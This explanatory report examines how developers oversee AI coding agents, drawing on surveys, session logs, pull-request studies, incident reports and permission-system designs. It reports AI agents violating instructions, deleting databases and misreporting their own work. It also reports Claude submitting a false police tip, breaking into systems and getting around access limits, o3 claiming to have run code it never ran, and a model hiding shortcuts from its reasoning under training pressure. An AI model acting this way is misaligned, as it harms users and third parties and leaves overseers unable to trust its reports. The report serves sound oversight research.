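### How far to trust the answers

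Developers can misjudge their own work even when they have just done it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

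METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down, but this has probably changed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR study that began in August 2025. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no change. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026.

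People can misjudge how much AI speeds them up even when the speed-up is real. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the effect of AI on their work. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

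METR has since tried a design that doesn't depend on such estimates. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all worked on the same task with one of two models. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with the older one achieved in eight. The pilot compared the two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

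METR's perception gap concerns speed, and developers' answers about their understanding or habits are not necessarily wrong by the same amount. To estimate how much time AI saved, a developer has to imagine doing the task without it. Remembering whether they usually read permission prompts is easier. Judging their own understanding is probably closer in difficulty to estimating time saved, because they would have to know what they had missed. In the experiments with quizzes and planted errors, self-ratings were only loosely related to measured understanding.

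Researchers also have trouble verifying who is answering their surveys. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They excluded 251 because people had finished too quickly, and five because the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. One rejected response had an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". Strict screening helps, but it can remove genuine answers and miss convincing fake ones. None of these surveys used a random sample of developers, so the percentages can't be applied to developers in general.

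Developers have a reason to present themselves as careful, so the 47.7% who said they read prompts carefully is more likely to be too high than too low. Admissions of carelessness are more believable, at least as minimum figures. Salerno and colleagues think more than a third of their respondents had probably become less careful about prompts, because the reported figure counts only people who noticed the change and admitted it.

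The same bias could affect the comparison between code review and action approval. If some of the 105 developers who said they reviewed code carefully were exaggerating, they belong with the other 97. Misclassifying them would make the two groups look more alike, and could hide a real tendency for careful code reviewers to be more careful when approving actions.

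## What records of real sessions and pull requests show

Records of real sessions and pull requests show what developers approved, interrupted and merged during ordinary work, so they don't depend on developers' memories or on how careful they claim to be in surveys. But the records contain only what people typed or clicked, so a developer who spends ten minutes reading a diff can leave the same record as one who spends ten minutes away from the desk.

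### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The 93% approval rate that Salerno and colleagues cite appears in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%. At that rate, a developer who sees 70 prompts a day refuses about two of them.

Anthropic thinks many users approve prompts by reflex, although careful readers would also approve most of them. Users reject Claude's plans much more often, 39% of the time, so they clearly pay attention to some requests. The two kinds of request are only roughly comparable, though, because rejecting a plan may just mean asking for an improvement, while there is seldom any reason to refuse a test run.

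The approval rate also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python command, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts.

Anthropic has also compared users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the agent's work between one instruction and the next.)

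Experienced users may have become inattentive, first skimming the approval prompts and then turning them off. Or they may have changed how they supervise, letting routine steps run without review while they watch for problems. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a user who sees prompts can stop a bad action by refusing it, while a user who has switched them off can only interrupt. Suppose a new user sees three prompts per turn and refuses 7% of them. The share of turns with at least one refusal is then:

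1 − 0.93³ ≈ 20%

An experienced user who sees no prompts and interrupts 9% of turns would step in less than half as often, so interruptions can rise while total intervention falls.

Users also interrupted Claude for mixed reasons. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests they were following the work. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 14%, because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves.

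Experienced users differ from new ones in other ways. Anthropic included only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. Those who stayed may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The averages also don't show whether the people who switch off prompts are the same people who interrupt.

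To distinguish inattention from watchfulness, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time and examine what they did around risky actions. Watchful users should interrupt dangerous actions quickly, and more often than routine ones. Inattentive users should interrupt both at about the same rate, or only once the damage is obvious. Measuring how long users take to answer a prompt would also help, since watchful users should take longer over risky commands.

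Anthropic has run one test of this kind, but it covered only permission prompts. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

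This is good evidence that people stop reading prompts, and the decline fits habituation. The exact figures may not apply to developers at work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people review prompts. The test doesn't show how well experienced users watch an agent that runs without prompts.

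Approval records will also cover less of developers' work. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions with the automatic check as under the previous default.

### Whole sessions from open-source projects

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides individual sessions, whereas Anthropic publishes totals. The sessions come from developers who had installed a tool from the company Entire, which saves each session's prompts, replies and tool calls to the project's public repository. When a developer commits a change (saves it to the project's history), the tool also works out which lines the agent wrote and which a person wrote. The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 repositories. By September, the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories.

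In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. In 25%, the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other work, such as explaining code or finding bugs. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns, and users interrupted agents in 4.5%. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted it. The studies may have counted questions differently, since an agent can ask through a special tool or end its reply with a question. In the login example, asking whether the database contained anything important would have saved the test accounts. But an agent with clear instructions shouldn't need to ask often, and the records don't show how many questions would have been useful.

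About 59% of the code that agents produced survived into commits, up from 44% in the April release. Developers chose not to commit most of the rest. The true survival rate is probably lower, because the dataset excludes sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent did. The sample is also unusual, since it includes only developers who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own repository.

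More code survived when the agent wrote almost everything (65%) than when the developer and agent shared the work (56%). As Baumann and colleagues note, the agent's code may have been better, or the developers may have scrutinised it less. A security scanner found that the almost entirely agent-written commits introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when they shared the work. The higher rate makes lower scrutiny more plausible, but developers may also have given the agent different kinds of work in those sessions, and a third of all the scanner's findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside automation scripts.

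Discarding code shows that a developer judged it, but not that they read it, because someone can discard a change after seeing a button in the wrong place.

Developers in these sessions also seemed to pay attention to plans. In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent had just finished a plan, although finishing a plan made up only 0.1% of all steps. Some of these interruptions may have been rejected plans. Either way, developers seem to step in most readily just before the agent starts making changes, when they can still judge the whole approach at once.

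### When developers push back

Developers in SWE-chat pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, refusing its work or reporting a failure. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what goes wrong in such cases, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The studies overlap, because 5,785 of these sessions came from SWE-chat. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories.

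Tang and colleagues counted an episode of misalignment when a developer's correction or complaint revealed a breakdown between the developer and the agent. A language model searched the sessions for episodes, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

| Form of misalignment | Share of episodes | Example |
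|---|---|---|
| Violating an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% | Expanding a small database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Adding endless scrolling instead of separate pages |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | Calling a feature complete when it fails on first use |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Adding a test that expects the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Blaming old settings for real errors in the code |
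| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | Changing a presentation's format in response to a question about it |
| Running a malformed command | 2.9% | Using one shell's syntax in another |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can take several forms.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only consequence was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, the agent repeatedly changed the settings of a login system and destroyed existing user data. The proportions are rough, because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample.

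For just 1,504 episodes (9.3%), the conversation showed how the problem ended. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed it after the developer explicitly pushed back. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%.

The 91% figure shows that when a developer had to point out a problem, the visible repair usually depended on that intervention. It does not apply to all misalignments, because the outcome of most episodes is unknown. It also doesn't show how often agents catch their own errors, since the study counts an episode only if a developer complained and so mostly misses errors that an agent fixed before anyone mentioned them.

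### Mistakes that nobody mentions

The study's main blind spot is that it counts only the mistakes that a developer noticed and mentioned to the agent:

recorded mistakes = actual mistakes × share that developers notice and mention

If agents made 20 mistakes per 100 instructions and developers mentioned half of them, the records would show ten. The records would show eight if agents made only 16 mistakes and developers still mentioned half, but also if agents still made 20 and developers mentioned only 40%.

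Trends in these records are hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment episodes per instruction fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better agents probably explain part of the fall. But the later sessions also included more work in terminals, where the recorded rate was lower than in code editors (0.05 episodes per instruction compared with 0.13). Developers may also have noticed a smaller share of the misalignment that occurred.

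This count can make an agent look worse when the developer using it is more careful. In the login example, a developer who reads the diff and complains about the sample token would add an episode, while one who believes the final report and closes the session would add none, despite the deleted accounts and the token that still expires early.

Violated instructions may also rank first in the table partly because developers notice them most easily. Developers know what they told the agent not to do, so they can recognise a violation without reading any code. Silent faults are harder to find, as the test by Dissanayake and colleagues showed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their records are more complete for violated instructions than for small coding errors, which developers may fix themselves without comment.

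The blind spot could also affect the comparison between terminals and editors. Faulty code accounted for 8.5% of episodes in terminals and 22.9% in editors. Agents in terminals may write better code, or developers who use them may look at the code less and so notice fewer faults. Tang and colleagues caution that the two settings also differ in which agents developers use and the work developers give them.

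In terminals, 39% of episodes with damage affected the wider project or outside systems, compared with 14% in editors. For example, an agent might publish the wrong page to a live website. Reading the code more carefully would not necessarily reveal this kind of damage.

### Pull requests with little discussion

Pull requests show what happens when an agent's code reaches other people. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) adds 174,567 human-written pull requests to a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub, drawn from the same projects and period. It counts a pull request as joint work if it came from a developer's account and involved an agent. It also calculates how much of each project's existing code the developer had written.

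| Who opened the merged pull request | Number | No feedback from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with an agent, top half of the project's authors | 4,953 | 61% | 1.0 days |
| Developer with an agent, no earlier code in the project | 13,618 | 87% | 0.2 days |
| Developer alone, top half of the project's authors | 54,261 | 15% | 2.3 days |
| Developer alone, no earlier code in the project | 80,396 | 23% | 3.7 days |

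Of the merged joint pull requests, 79% had no comment or review from another person, compared with about 20% of the human-written ones. Newcomers normally get more feedback than established developers, but they got less when working with agents. Merged pull requests from newcomers working with agents averaged 0.18 comments, compared with 2.99 for newcomers working alone.

There are other possible explanations for this apparent collapse in oversight. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers may have used agents mainly for easy tasks, which need little discussion. They also didn't link different accounts belonging to the same person, so some apparent newcomers may have been established members of the project. That would help explain why so many of them got code merged within hours without any comments.

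The measure also doesn't count checking by the person who opened the pull request. A developer could read every line of an agent's code before submitting it, and the project's history would still show no review. Another person commented on or reviewed 98% of the merged pull requests that an agent's own account had opened. One reason may be that the developer who assigned the task counted as another person in these cases.

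*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, 61% had no recorded review and only 16% had any visible human participation. But in the projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

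Commands to an AI, such as telling it to fix an error, made up 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failing check is directing the work but may not have evaluated the code.

The two studies found different review rates even for human-written pull requests. Among those that were merged, about 20% had no human feedback in Gao's data, while 69% had no visible human participation in Duma's. The studies used different samples and counted reviews differently. Duma and colleagues treated a silent approval as no review, so a lack of comments is poor evidence that nobody looked at a pull request.

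AI-written code can also lead to more discussion once a review starts. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The analysis covers only pull requests that people discussed, so it is consistent with many agent pull requests getting no comments. The extra rounds might mean that reviewers were more careful, that the code was worse, or that asking an agent for another revision takes little effort.

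*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter had the strongest relationship with whether a project merged the code, for both human and agent pull requests. If a comparison doesn't account for the submitter, differences between submitters could therefore look like an effect of AI.

### Why records can't show understanding

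Records can show what developers did, even if they might forget or deny it. Users approve almost every prompt, many turn prompts off, and people often merge an agent's code without a comment from anyone else. Records can sometimes rule out careful reading. Nobody reads a long, unfamiliar command in half a second, and if someone merges 2,000 new lines one minute after the pull request opens, no other reviewer has studied them in that time.

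But the same behaviour can come from very different levels of understanding. An expert may approve a command at once because they know what it does, while a beginner may hesitate for a minute and then approve it without understanding it. One developer may correct an agent repeatedly because the app looks wrong, without knowing how the code works, while another may commit everything unchanged after following it line by line. Rahman and colleagues raise a similar problem for pull requests, since repositories rarely contain reasons that reviewers don't state.

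Developers' questions come closest to showing what they know. In SWE-chat, the most common specific purpose of a prompt was to understand existing code or behaviour, at 18.2%. This shows that developers often want to understand the code and don't fully understand it when they ask. It doesn't show whether they understood the answer, or what the developers who never asked already knew.

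## Incidents and tests in which the agent's own report was wrong or missing

Records of ordinary sessions mostly show the mistakes that a developer noticed. Incident reports can also cover mistakes that nobody noticed at the time, because someone later worked out what the agent had done. These reports don't show how often such mistakes happen, since people mostly publish the dramatic cases. But a well-documented incident can show whether the agent's action was visible, whether anyone looked at it, whether the agent's account was true, and how long it took someone to find out.

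### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days building an application and posting about it on X. He was using an agent from Replit, a company that lets people write and host software in a browser. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, even though Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission.

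When Lemkin asked about the missing data, the agent confirmed that it had deleted it and said it had "panicked" when the database looked empty. It also said that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried the feature and it worked. The agent had reported the deletion correctly but was wrong about whether it was permanent, which mattered more by then. Dhanorkar and colleagues list the case among irreversible errors, as anyone who believed the agent would have, even though the data was recovered.

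The agent's stated reason deserves little weight, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards from whatever is in the conversation, and Lemkin had no way to check it. Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with invented data and false test results. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable, but most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts, which don't make clear whether the command was visible on the screen before it ran.

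*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Alexey Grigorev's account of a deletion in February 2026, describes a different kind of failure. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on working with data. He was using Claude Code to set up another website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages, but the list was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began to create duplicates of things that already existed.

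Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to remove the duplicates, and supplied the files from the old computer. The agent loaded the old list, which included the live course platform. It then proposed having Terraform destroy everything on the list, as a cleaner way of removing the duplicates. This sounded logical to Grigorev, who let it go ahead. The command deleted the platform, its database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Grigorev discovered the loss the same night because the site was down. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a copy and restored the database about a day later.

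In this case the agent announced the action, Grigorev read the announcement, and the agent did what it had announced. Grigorev understood the command but not what it would apply to, because the list had changed. A more honest agent would not have helped much. Grigorev needed to see what the command would delete, either in the announcement or by checking the list, before agreeing.

### A false tip to the police

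The incident that took longest to discover involved an agent that was browsing websites, not writing code, but the problem applies to any agent that can reach outside services. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October.

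Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about a killing. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and described seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that, according to the company, the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

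The instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but not from submitting forms in general. Developers who rely on a list of forbidden actions likewise have to think of each kind of harm in advance.

The invented statement was in the message to the police, while Anthropic's own record was accurate enough for the company to quote the message months later. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs. Anyone who opened the right log could have seen the action, but nobody opened it for ten weeks.

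| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the action shown? | Unclear before it ran | Yes, the agent announced it | Yes, in the test logs |
| Did anyone read it in time? | No | Yes | No |
| Was the agent's account true? | About the deletion, yes; about recovery, no | Yes, but it left out what the command would delete | The tip was false; the log was accurate |
| How long until someone knew? | Probably within a day | The same night | 72 days |

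Lemkin and Grigorev found out quickly because they had lost something they were using. Anthropic lost nothing when its model contacted the police, so nothing prompted anyone to look, and the recipient's spam filter had made a complaint unlikely. A developer whose agent empties a database will probably notice within days. If the agent messages a stranger or changes a setting on someone else's system, the developer may not find out until that person complains.

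The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, describes another, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. In other cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. An action log would show a shortened link but not necessarily where it led.

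Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world effects, but it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

### Searching logs that nobody has read

Anthropic had more reason than most companies to examine its logs, but it initially missed three cases of Claude breaking into real organisations' systems. It found them in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts (full session records) from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet.

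Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR. The transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read the full set and 77 years to read the smaller one. A company at this scale has to use software to select which records a person sees. An individual developer has far fewer records, but 20 sessions a week with 40 actions each would still produce 800 actions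 a week to review.

The wider search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious or worse. Anthropic published that result on 9 September and found the false police tip 19 days later. These findings are consistent, since a false tip is less serious than a break-in. But a search for serious incidents can find nothing new while smaller ones remain undetected in the records.

Anthropic also found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it had done in the four incidents, and that in some cases it tried to stop the task. That is reassuring, but an honest report can still be wrong. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation would report an attack on a practice target, and a reader who shared that belief would see no reason to worry.

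These numbers can't show how often break-ins happen in ordinary development. Three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because most runs in the larger set had no internet access and so could not have included a break-in. In these tests, Claude was also instructed to carry out attacks and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models.

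### Claims that the work is finished

False reports about everyday coding are far more common than incidents like these. Tang and colleagues found about 3,600 episodes in which agents misreported their own work, or roughly one for every six sessions studied, counting only episodes that a developer complained about.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web page that summarises part of an Anthropic system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), gives results from the company's monitoring. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single outputs from the model). If a session has about 40 completions, that is at most one session in 12,500. Working around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or at most one session in 250.

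Differences in models and kinds of work partly explain the gap between one in six and one in 12,500, and the monitoring could count only the cases it recognised. But the two figures also measure different things. Tang and colleagues would count a misreport if an agent called a feature complete and it failed on first use, even if nothing in the session suggested deceit. A developer about to release that feature needs to know whether the report is accurate, so the higher figure is more relevant, and a low rate of dishonesty is not a good reason to skip checking the report.

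Some false claims are about actions the model never took. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 without giving it a tool for running code. It often claimed to have run code anyway, and gave elaborate justifications when users challenged it. In some conversations, it said it had run the code on its own laptop.

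The Transluce researchers suggested a partial explanation. The system removed o3's earlier reasoning from the conversation after each reply, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, that reasoning was no longer in its input, and o3 produced a plausible story instead. The same can happen with a coding agent after the harness has condensed a long session. Asking the agent afterwards why it reset the database is therefore a weak check, unless it checks the log before answering. Newer models probably describe their actions more accurately, but a model still can't report faithfully on something missing from its input.

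An agent could also wrongly report that a task is impossible. This report needs checking, just as a report that all tests pass does, but developers may be less inclined to check it because there is no result to test.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Reviewers of a pull request often start from the agent's description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They labelled 974 by hand and identified 406 with a serious mismatch, or 1.7% of the total. The most common kind of mismatch, at 45.4%, was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made.

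The true share could be higher, because people read only a small part of the dataset. The study also looked for serious mismatches between the description and the diff. A description can match the diff and still omit everything the agent did outside it, as the final report in the login example omitted the deleted accounts.

Projects merged 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others, and took an average of 55.8 hours to merge the mismatched ones, compared with 16.0 for the others. Reviewers may have caught the mismatches and lost confidence in the rest of the change. But pull requests that lack some of the promised work are also likely to be worse in other ways, so reviewers could have rejected many of them without comparing the description with the code. Projects still merged about 115 pull requests whose descriptions were seriously wrong. Those descriptions would mislead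 someone who later reads the project's history to find out when or why a feature was added.

At a 1.7% error rate, a reviewer who handles ten agent pull requests a day would get about one seriously wrong description every six working days. Most of these would be harmless if the reviewer read the diff. The descriptions matter most for pull requests that nobody reads closely, and projects merge many agent pull requests without a comment from another person.

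### Whether reasoning traces show the real reasons

Many developers who doubt an agent's report turn to its reasoning trace. The trace can leave out what influenced the agent's decision, even though it appears to show how the agent reached it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what influenced the output.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces disclose what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting that a certain answer was correct. If the hint changed a model's answer, a faithful trace should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

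These models are old, and failing to mention a hint in a quiz is a minor omission. The method is still useful because the researchers knew what had caused the change. In an ordinary coding session, nobody knows the cause. In the login example, the agent might explain in its trace that it used the longer-lived sample token to make the test more realistic. A developer could judge whether that reason was good but couldn't tell whether it was the agent's actual reason.

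Traces are more informative when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks. A complicated plan to get into a restricted system would probably leave signs in the trace. But a model can change one number in a test's setup file without writing any reasoning, so a trace that doesn't mention such a change is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

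Training can also make traces less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that just returns the answer a test expects. Training shifts a model towards whatever scores better, so penalizing the reasoning could lead the model either to take fewer shortcuts or to write about them less.

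The model wrote about them less. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% at the end. Language about shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that indicated shortcuts rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the beginning there were 126 at the end:

silent shortcuts at the beginning = 100 × 0.112 ≈ 11

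silent shortcuts at the end = 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

Someone who judged the model by its traces would have seen a large improvement, when the number of hidden shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), this was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore likely caused the change, although two runs are limited evidence. Even at the end, nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts were still visible in the trace. Reading the trace would catch many problems, but a clean trace would be weak evidence that there were none.

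Developers can't tell from a reasoning trace what pressures shaped it in training, and the companies that make models don't always know how far a model can control what it writes in its trace. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than any current model on a test of this control, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist. A model that can control its trace doesn't necessarily do so to mislead anyone. Many developers also see only a summary of the reasoning, which could leave out more.

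### Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word

A final report, a pull request description, a reasoning trace and an answer to a follow-up question all come from the same model. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources, because the same mistaken belief can appear in all of them. For example, an agent that mistakes a database for a test copy will call it a test copy in all four.

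The diff is more dependable than the agent's report because version-control software calculates it by comparing the files. The harness writes the action log, so the log contains the commands that ran, even if the agent omits them from its final report. Other systems also keep records. A cloud provider can list what someone deleted and when, and a developer can query a database to count its rows.

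In the login example, a developer could check the most important claims in a few minutes:

| Claim or omission | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | Put back the original test setup and run the login test again | It fails, because the one-hour sample token still expires an hour early |
| No mention of the database | Count the accounts in it | The hand-entered accounts are gone |
| No mention of a package | Install and run the project on a clean machine | It stops with an error about the missing package |

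The first check is the most useful because it tests the agent's code against a standard the agent did not change. Rerunning the tests with the edited setup file would give the same pass as before, even on a separate server that runs them automatically.

These checks establish what happened, and they can show that a stated reason is false. For example, if the agent wrote in its trace that it reset the database because the database was already empty, a backup from an hour earlier can show whether it was. The checks can't establish the agent's real reason, but developers usually don't need to know it to decide whether to keep a change. They can look at what the change does and whether the task needed it.

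Independent records also have to be ones the agent can't alter. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These show that such tampering is possible but don't establish that it is common. Claude Code keeps its log as an ordinary file on the developer's machine, so an agent with permission to run any command could in principle edit it. A copy on a server the agent can't write to would be stronger evidence, as would the cloud provider's own record.

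An accurate report doesn't guarantee that developers understand the code. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the agent showed users each edit and summarised what it had done, and nothing suggests that the summaries were false, yet agent users understood their code less well.

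## Designs that decide when the agent stops and asks

Independent records help a developer find out what an agent has done. To prevent a harmful action, the harness has to stop the agent before the action runs and have a person, a rule or another model decide whether the agent may continue. Frequent stops give developers more chances to catch a mistake, but they also produce many similar prompts, which developers stop reading.

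### The main designs

In the strictest design, the harness requires the developer's approval before every action, although products usually exempt harmless ones such as reading project files. The developer can refuse any command but has to judge it without knowing what the agent will do next.

Standing rules let the developer make some of these decisions in advance by allowing a command, forbidding it, or having the harness ask each time. The harness typically compares the rule with the text of the command, so a rule against a certain reset command blocks that command every time but doesn't block a differently named script that does the same thing.

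A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, for example by allowing access to the project folder but not the internet. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs access to anything else. This protects everything outside the sandbox even if nobody understands the command, but it doesn't protect what is inside. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

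The developer can also approve a plan before the agent changes anything. One decision then covers many actions, but the plan can't include steps the agent finds it needs only after a test fails. At a checkpoint, the agent pauses partway through so the developer can review the work so far. Unlike a permission prompt, a checkpoint mostly covers actions the agent has already taken.

In automatic review, a second model decides whether an action may run. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) justify using a separate model on the grounds that the main agent is optimised to finish the task, so it may treat a limit as another obstacle.

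Finally, the harness can adjust the agent's autonomy to the developer, using earlier approvals and refusals to decide when to ask.

### How products combine the designs

According to OpenAI, Codex's sandbox determines what a command can do, and its approval policy determines when Codex must ask. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. The request goes to the user by default, but a reviewer agent can answer it instead. Developers can also turn off both the sandbox and the prompts. *Running Codex safely* reports that OpenAI requires the sandbox for its own staff, uses automatic review, and makes Codex get approval before connecting to unfamiliar internet domains.

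Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order in which it checks an action:

1. The developer's own rules apply first, with some exceptions.
2. Reading files and editing them in the project folder then go ahead without review, apart from a few protected files.
3. A classifier reviews almost everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. The developer gets a notification and can approve the action.

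After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

The classifier also considers limits the developer mentions in conversation, such as "keep the test accounts." But it rereads the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when the harness condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

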